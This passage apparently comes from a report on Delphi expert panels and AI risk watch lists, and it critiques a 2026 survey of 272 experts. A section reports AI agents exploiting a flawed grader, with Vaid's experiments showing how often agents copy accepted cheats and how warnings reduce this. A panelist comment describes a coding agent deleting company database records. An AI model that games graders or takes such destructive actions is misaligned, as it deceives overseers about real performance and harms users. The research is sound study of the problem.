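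The owner also has to find that evidence, and software can help. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes one tool that searches the news and another that sorts documents by their similarity to ones a person has marked as relevant. In tests, the sorting tool could in theory have avoided about 65% of the manual reading while still finding 95% of the relevant documents. It would suit an owner who already knows what to look for, but it is riskier for discovering new hazards, which may not resemble anything already marked. The news tool ranks an article lower if only one search finds it than if several do.

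### Two early signals and a decisive test

The entry on cheating agents would soon have needed its first update. In September 2026, *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) described a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open problems. After about an hour, they had correctly solved 37, and one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick for exploiting it spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes they had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in under competitive pressure.

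This story is alarming but would not meet the entry's threshold, because it is a single run with no comparison group. It can't show how many agents would have found the flaw or used it without seeing others do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises the same doubt about an incident in which agents shared exploits on a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have encouraged agents that were already inclined to do so. The owner should have recorded both cases, kept the entry open and asked for a controlled test.

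In November, Vaid published work covering 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, the main outcome and a predicted range of results in a written protocol.

In one experiment, Vaid planted accepted cheats and decided how many each agent would see, while keeping the problems and the rule the same. Planting them was crucial because, in a team that produces its own cheats, some problems may lead agents to cheat more often. Those problems would both fill the shared record with cheats and make the next agent more likely to cheat.

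| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

All three differences exceed the entry's 20 points. The comparison group was essential because only 7% of gpt-5.6-luna agents had cheated when working alone in an earlier experiment, and comparing 96% with that figure would have overstated the teammate's effect. Part of the increase probably came from a sentence in the team instructions that told agents the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents who worked alone with an empty record and read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and didn't read it.

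Vaid then changed one detail at a time to find out what caused the copying. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Both the label and the working example therefore affect what agents do, so a company that marks bad code as rejected but leaves it where other agents can read it has solved only part of the problem.

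A good test must also be able to show that a warning was wrong, and some of these results do count against the broadest version of this one. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks of 256 agents, cheating had spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

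The experiments also tested whether warnings reduce cheating. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings worked less well when they came late. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat.

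One weakness is that language models did the final check on which submissions were cheats, although they did not know which group a submission came from. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. So the study settles whether several current models copy accepted cheats in this setting, but a regulator can't learn from it how often a first cheat appears in companies' agent teams or how much damage follows. The owner should mark the original question as answered, record those two as new questions and set another review date. The study team should also send the results to the 18 panelists who gave the hazard a 3.

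### How often lone warnings prove right

The example of the cheating agents was chosen because the warning proved right, so it can't be used to estimate how often such warnings are justified. No study seems to have followed a large set of single-mention hazards from Delphi panels, including the ones that came to nothing. Panels rarely publish these hazards, which makes them hard to follow. Stories about ignored experts are no substitute, because people rarely write about the ones who were wrong.

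The closest evidence concerns warnings that somebody took up. The first of the conservation scans included microplastics years before they became a major public concern, but a panel had voted to include them. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of a health or environmental risk, and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. That suggests people exaggerate how often precautions prove pointless. But regulators usually had some evidence before they acted, and some of the 88 risks were still uncertain, so the low number can't be applied to an idea that one panelist wrote in a questionnaire.

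It is also hard to tell whether a warning was right, because precautions may prevent the harm. A fair count would therefore record separately whether a test confirmed the mechanism and whether anyone was hurt.

Watch lists could produce this record if their owners published every outcome. If tests confirmed five of the first 100 entries, the underlying rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. That range is wide, but even its lower end is above 0.86%, the break-even rate for the imperfect test in the earlier cost example. If tests confirmed none of the 100, the team would have good reason to demand more evidence before adding entries.

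### False alarms, delay and neglect

Most entries will probably be mistakes, and tests will make some of them look real. In the earlier example, 2% of suspected hazards are real, and a test detects 60% of those but raises a false alarm for 10% of the rest. Only about 11% of positive results would be correct. If a second, independent test is also positive, the figure rises to 42%. A first positive result should therefore lead to another test, ideally by different people using different methods, because rerunning a flawed experiment would repeat its flaw. Burdensome rules should usually wait, unless the possible harm is so large or so hard to reverse that even an 11% chance is too high.

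Companies can also use published dissent to delay rules they dislike. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote, "Doubt is our product." If 19 of 20 panelists consider a hazard serious, the remaining one should not be able to turn that into "experts are divided". It helps to print the numbers next to the statement and to ask dissenters to disclose who pays them and whether they doubt the hazard itself or only the proposed precaution. The team can disclose an employer's industry without naming the panelist. It should set the publication date in advance so that writing a dissent can't postpone the report.

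The list will most likely fail because nobody reads it. If each entry needs an hour's review twice a year, 30 entries take 60 hours a year. If the panel adds ten entries every year and removes none, after five years there will be 80, which take 160 hours a year. A limit of 30 entries would force the team to choose which to keep, but it might drop the strangest ones first. To guard against that, the team should remove an entry only under that entry's own removal rule or after a review with a published reason.

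Owners change jobs too, and an entry without an owner is soon forgotten. The organization that commissioned the panel should therefore assign entries to posts as well as to people, and make the reviews part of somebody's paid work. Readers don't need all 30 entries every time, so each new edition of the main report could have one page on what changed. In autumn 2026, that page would have started with the cheating agents.

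## Checking a finished study: the 2026 survey of 272 experts

Most people first hear of a panel when its ranking comes out. They can still check whether an unusual hazard could have reached the list and stayed on it, though it's too late to change the questionnaire. Several published checklists help with parts of this check.

### What existing checklists cover

Khodyakov and colleagues end their RAND manual with a tool for judging Delphi studies. It has 16 questions, four of them about the features that define the method: anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback and statistical summaries. A "no" to any of these four lowers the study's overall grade by at least one level. The other 12 cover topics such as recruitment, pilot tests and attrition, but none covers items that panelists added or the team dropped. Elsewhere, the manual describes teams adding suggestions that had "sufficient support",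 which a hazard mentioned only once can hardly have. The manual also recommends quoting dissenting views, but no question in the tool covers this.

Two other checklists are reporting guidelines, which set out what authors should include in an article. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) gives 35 items for health research. Authors should state whether panelists could propose new items, and list every item the team modified or removed, with the reason and the stage. ACCORD has no item on dissent. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) presents DELPHISTAR, a 38-item checklist. Its items cover how the team handled dissent, which perspectives were missing and the results of each round, but not whether panelists could add anything.

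Both teams used Delphi panels to write their guidelines, and some useful items fell just short of the cut-offs. Gattrell and colleagues required 80% agreement in at least two rounds. An item on the role of patients and the public got 87.5%, then 73.1%, then 76.0%. The steering committee unanimously put it back because patients are essential to some studies, though not all. The article describes this decision, so readers can object to it. Two items that would have helped readers look for lost hazards missed the DELPHISTAR panel's 75% threshold. An item on refusals and dropouts got 41 of 56 votes, one too few, and an item on making the data available got 34.

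A survey about AI does not have to follow either guideline. Gattrell and colleagues intended ACCORD only for health research, although *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* suggests that it may also be useful in the social and educational sciences. *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* recommends DELPHISTAR, with ACCORD as an alternative. But according to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, it is too early to tell how widely researchers will adopt either guideline.

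The checklist below is for readers interested specifically in unusual hazards. "Partly" means a tool has a related item that doesn't fully answer the question.

| Question about the study | RAND tool | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who was on the panel, and who was missing? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Could panelists name hazards before they saw a list? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 3. Could they add hazards later, and did the panel rate the additions? | No | Partly | No |
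| 4. Does the article list what the team merged, reworded or removed, and why? | No | Yes | No |
| 5. Could the rating scale record the harm that each hazard would do? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 6. Did panelists see the reasons of those who disagreed? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 7. Can readers compare the rounds, and the people who left with those who stayed? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 8. Does the article publish minority ratings and the reasons for them? | No | No | Partly |

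The survey by Saeri and colleagues (June 2026) is a good test because it is large and unusually well documented. It meets all four of RAND's core criteria, but a study can meet them without letting anyone name a new hazard.

### A list of 24 risks

The team ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and used the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository from the start. According to the study's supplement, the team chose the repository because it was the most comprehensive synthesis available. Its categories were also meant to be distinct from each other and together cover the full range of risks. The alternatives, such as the risk tiers in the EU's AI Act, were narrower, served a particular regulation or had the wrong level of detail.

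A longer list would also have meant much more work for panelists. For each risk in their field, they gave two sets of probabilities for its severity and 28 ratings of who was vulnerable or responsible. The average panelist claimed expertise in 8.4 of the 24 risks, which comes to about 250 answers.

These are good reasons for using the list to rank known risks, but less convincing evidence that the list is complete. The categories also overlap somewhat. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". It was also lucky that the repository had recently added multi-agent risks, since 109 of the 272 panelists claimed expertise in them.

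The article and its supplement describe no open first round and no way for panelists to add a risk. But panelists could write comments, and some used them to question the categories. One wanted another type of actor for people affected by AI decisions, such as someone refused a loan, although the "affected stakeholder" category seems to include them.

Another respondent wrote that most websites can hardly tell an AI agent on someone's device from the person who owns it, so the agent can deal with banks and governments in that person's name. This comment appears under "loss of consensus reality", which the questionnaire described in terms of personalized misinformation and filter bubbles. The team published the comment, but the panel never rated the hazard separately. A company that consults the ranking to decide whether to test for impersonation by agents will find only a score for the whole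 category.

An open question to all 272 panelists would have had a good chance of finding even a hazard that few experts would name. If each panelist had an independent 1% chance of naming a certain hazard, there would be a 93% chance that at least one of them did (1 − 0.99^272). The main drawback is the time it takes to code the answers. At the invented panel's rate of 7.5 mentions each, there would have been 2,040 mentions. Two people who each spent two minutes on every mention would have needed 136 hours between them. Limiting each panelist to one hazard would have cut this to about 18 hours, but people might then have named only their biggest worry.

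The team has made its data public. Before citing the survey as a search for new risks, readers should check the data for a write-in question or suggestions from panelists.

### Who rated what

Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. That standard suits a panel judging technical risks, but it excludes a nurse or teacher who has watched an AI system cause harm and doesn't work on AI. Of the panelists who gave a region, 79% were in Europe or North America.

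The team could track responses to 826 of its invitations, which led to 163 completed surveys. The remaining 40% or so of the panel apparently came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who are worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer.

Panelists rated only the risks they said they knew about, except when choosing their top concerns. This restriction keeps people who have never thought about a hazard from outvoting the few who have. Panelists could also answer "don't know" when asked about vulnerability and responsibility, although RAND advises against offering that option.

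However, the ratings then come from different groups of people. For example, 163 panelists claimed expertise in transparency but only 34 in environmental harm. If people who specialize in a risk tend to worry about it more, some of the difference between two risks' ratings comes from who rated them.

The question about top concerns partly makes up for this, because it let everyone choose up to three of the 24. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on that question but 20th by severity. Panelists may have been reacting to recent news, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale measured poorly. The question would have been a good place for a write-in option, since all panelists saw it and it required no detailed ratings.

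### Feedback, old answers and people who left

Between rounds, panelists saw the original comments and histograms of the group's ratings, with a summary above them. The supplement reproduces an AI-generated summary of 12 comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals. Language models often leave out rare opinions, but this summary kept the view that AI has no goals of its own and that the harm comes from human values in the model.

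Another panelist quoted that sentence and argued against it. They described a coding agent that deleted part of a company's database while working on a subtask it had set itself, and asked what would happen if the database held airline passenger records. Delphi is meant to encourage this sort of exchange. But one example can't show how often the summaries kept minority views or how many panelists read the comments underneath. Panelists also saw the numbers and reasons together, so it is hard to tell which changed anyone's mind.

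The questionnaire came with each panelist's earlier answers already filled in. This saved a lot of typing and probably protected dissenters, because keeping an unusual rating took no effort. But an unchanged answer could come from a panelist who had reconsidered and kept it, or from one who had clicked past it.

The article doesn't report ratings by round, so readers can't tell how far the ratings moved or whether the spread narrowed. Some published comments do describe individual changes. For example, one panelist raised the vulnerability of schools and universities to multi-agent risks from minimal to high after reading other people's comments. Another panelist wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The supplement's example of vulnerability feedback is labeled as coming from rounds 2 and 3, but its example of severity feedback is labeled as coming only from round 3.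 Panelists may therefore have had just one chance to revise their severity ratings after seeing the group's.

Of the 272 panelists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a good result for such a long questionnaire. But the article doesn't compare the first ratings of the 58 who left with those of the panelists who stayed. The departures may also have affected the results on top concerns. The article says all 272 panelists answered that question and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities, but no whole number of people out of 272 gives that percentage (58 is 21.3% and 59 is 21.7%). The five highest percentages all fit a total of 213, so the results probably leave out most of the people who quit.

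If the released data link each person's answers across rounds, another researcher could fill both gaps by tracking the ratings of the people who finished and then adding back the last ratings of those who left.

### A risk that the scale could not record

AI welfare, meaning the possible interests of sentient AI systems, was on the list from the beginning, and 48 panelists claimed expertise in it. It had therefore already passed the steps where panels usually lose unusual hazards.

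To rate severity, panelists divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A table described each level for ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy, but none of the ten covered harm to an AI system. The instructions for rating such harm were to "use the Human/Civil Rights column and adjust for AI systems where appropriate". The top level in that column was a human rights catastrophe affecting millions of people across continents, and panelists had to decide what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

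Their comments suggest that they were answering different questions. One panelist was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounted to nothing, but added that if AI systems could suffer, people might instantly cause far more suffering than factory farming ever has. Rounded to whole points, that view becomes 100 for "negligible" and zero for everything else. Another panelist was more concerned that people would wrongly believe AI systems had welfare and make harmful decisions as a result. These two dangers could call for opposite decisions about whether to protect AI systems, yet both fell under the same rating.

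The remaining questions had similar problems. The lists of actors and economic sectors did not include AI systems, so panelists could rate how vulnerable a software company or a hospital was to AI welfare risks, but not how vulnerable the AI was. One panelist rated only developers of general-purpose AI as vulnerable, reasoning that they would have to answer for having created a conscious being. Panelists also disagreed about whether they were rating responsibility for harm to AI systems or to people.

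Saeri and colleagues recognized the problem from the comments. They left AI welfare out of the main figures on severity, vulnerability and responsibility and reported its ratings in the supplement. They also warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. That was better than deleting the risk or printing its score without a warning.

However, the abstract still counts AI welfare when it reports that all 24 risks have more than a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, repeats this claim, and MIT's *Severity & Concern* describes an interactive chart of all 24 risks. The warning needs to appear wherever the score does, because someone who sees only a chart may assume that experts considered AI welfare and found it minor. Limiting the claim to the 23 risks that the scale could measure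 would have been safer.

A better pilot test could have caught this earlier. The team tested its questionnaire on six experts and, as a result, raised the lower limit for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. It could also have written one example of harm for each of the 24 risks and tried to place it on the scale. At two minutes per example, this would have taken 48 minutes, and the AI welfare example would not have fit. A panel that accepts new hazards needs this test even more, because people may add harms that the scale wasn't designed to cover.

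### How the study reported disagreement

The study dropped no risk for lack of agreement. The team applied no consensus threshold to severity, because it wanted to preserve the experts' uncertainty, and it published probabilities for all five severity levels. The article treats who is vulnerable as mostly a factual question that better evidence could settle, and who should be responsible as a question that depends partly on values. On severity, panelists disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe is.

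But the published distributions are averages across experts, which can hide a split. The confidence intervals give a rough idea of how far apart the panelists were. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. With about 120 raters, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of around 25 percentage points, so the answers can't have clustered near 21.5%. Most likely, many panelists gave much lower numbers and a minority gave much higher ones. A histogram of individual answers for each risk would show this directly.

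The team did define consensus for vulnerability and responsibility, but the definitions in the main text and the supplement differ. Both require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. The main text also requires more than 60% to be exactly on the median, whereas the supplement requires more than 50%. If 55 of 100 panelists give a 4, 40 give a 3 or a 5, and five give a 1 or a 2, the panel has reached consensus under the supplement's definition but not under the main text's. The difference affects which ratings the article marks as agreed but doesn't affect which risks stay on the list.

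The supplement also has three to five comments on each risk, which is more than most studies publish. The team chose comments that were representative, distinct, concrete and clear. "Representative" meant that a comment reflected a pattern among several experts, which made a concern held by only one person less likely to appear, though "distinct" favored reasoning that the other excerpts lacked. Still, a hazard's absence from the excerpts is poor evidence that no panelist mentioned it. Including one more comment per risk, chosen because nobody else had made the point, would have added only 24 excerpts.

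### What readers can conclude about other hazards

The survey set out to rank 24 risks, and it is useful for seeing how these experts compare them. Small differences in score mean little, such as those among the five most severe risks, which scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The authors also warn that experts on a subject often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

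A category's score also doesn't apply to every hazard inside it. Some panelists who rated multi-agent risks may have had copied cheating in mind, but the score can't show how serious they thought it was. The team acknowledges that its categories may hide such distinctions.

The ranking is no evidence about the importance of a hazard outside the 24 listed. If panelists could not add to the list, even a serious hazard would be missing from the results if it wasn't already there. It would therefore be wrong to write that 272 experts had considered such a hazard and found it less important than the others. A reader might still have some doubts about a hazard that dozens of published frameworks also left out, but that evidence comes from the taxonomy rather than the panel.

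If the survey had asked an open question, a hazard's absence from the answers would have been stronger evidence that it wasn't serious. If each panelist had a 1% chance of naming a particular serious hazard and a 0.1% chance of naming a particular trivial one, all 272 would fail to mention the serious hazard about 6.5% of the time and the trivial one about 76% of the time. A hazard's absence would then reduce the odds that it was serious to about a twelfth of their earlier value. The reduction would be smaller if the panelists had all read the same papers, and there would be no reduction if serious new hazards were no easier to think of than trivial ones.

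The team could still run part of this search by emailing the 214 people who finished and asking, "Which serious harm from AI did our 24 categories leave out or hide?" If half replied and each had a 1% chance of naming a particular hazard, there would be a 66% chance that at least one would name it. The real chance is probably lower, because they have worked through the same list three times and it may have narrowed what comes to mind. It would be sensible to also ask some experts who have never seen the list.
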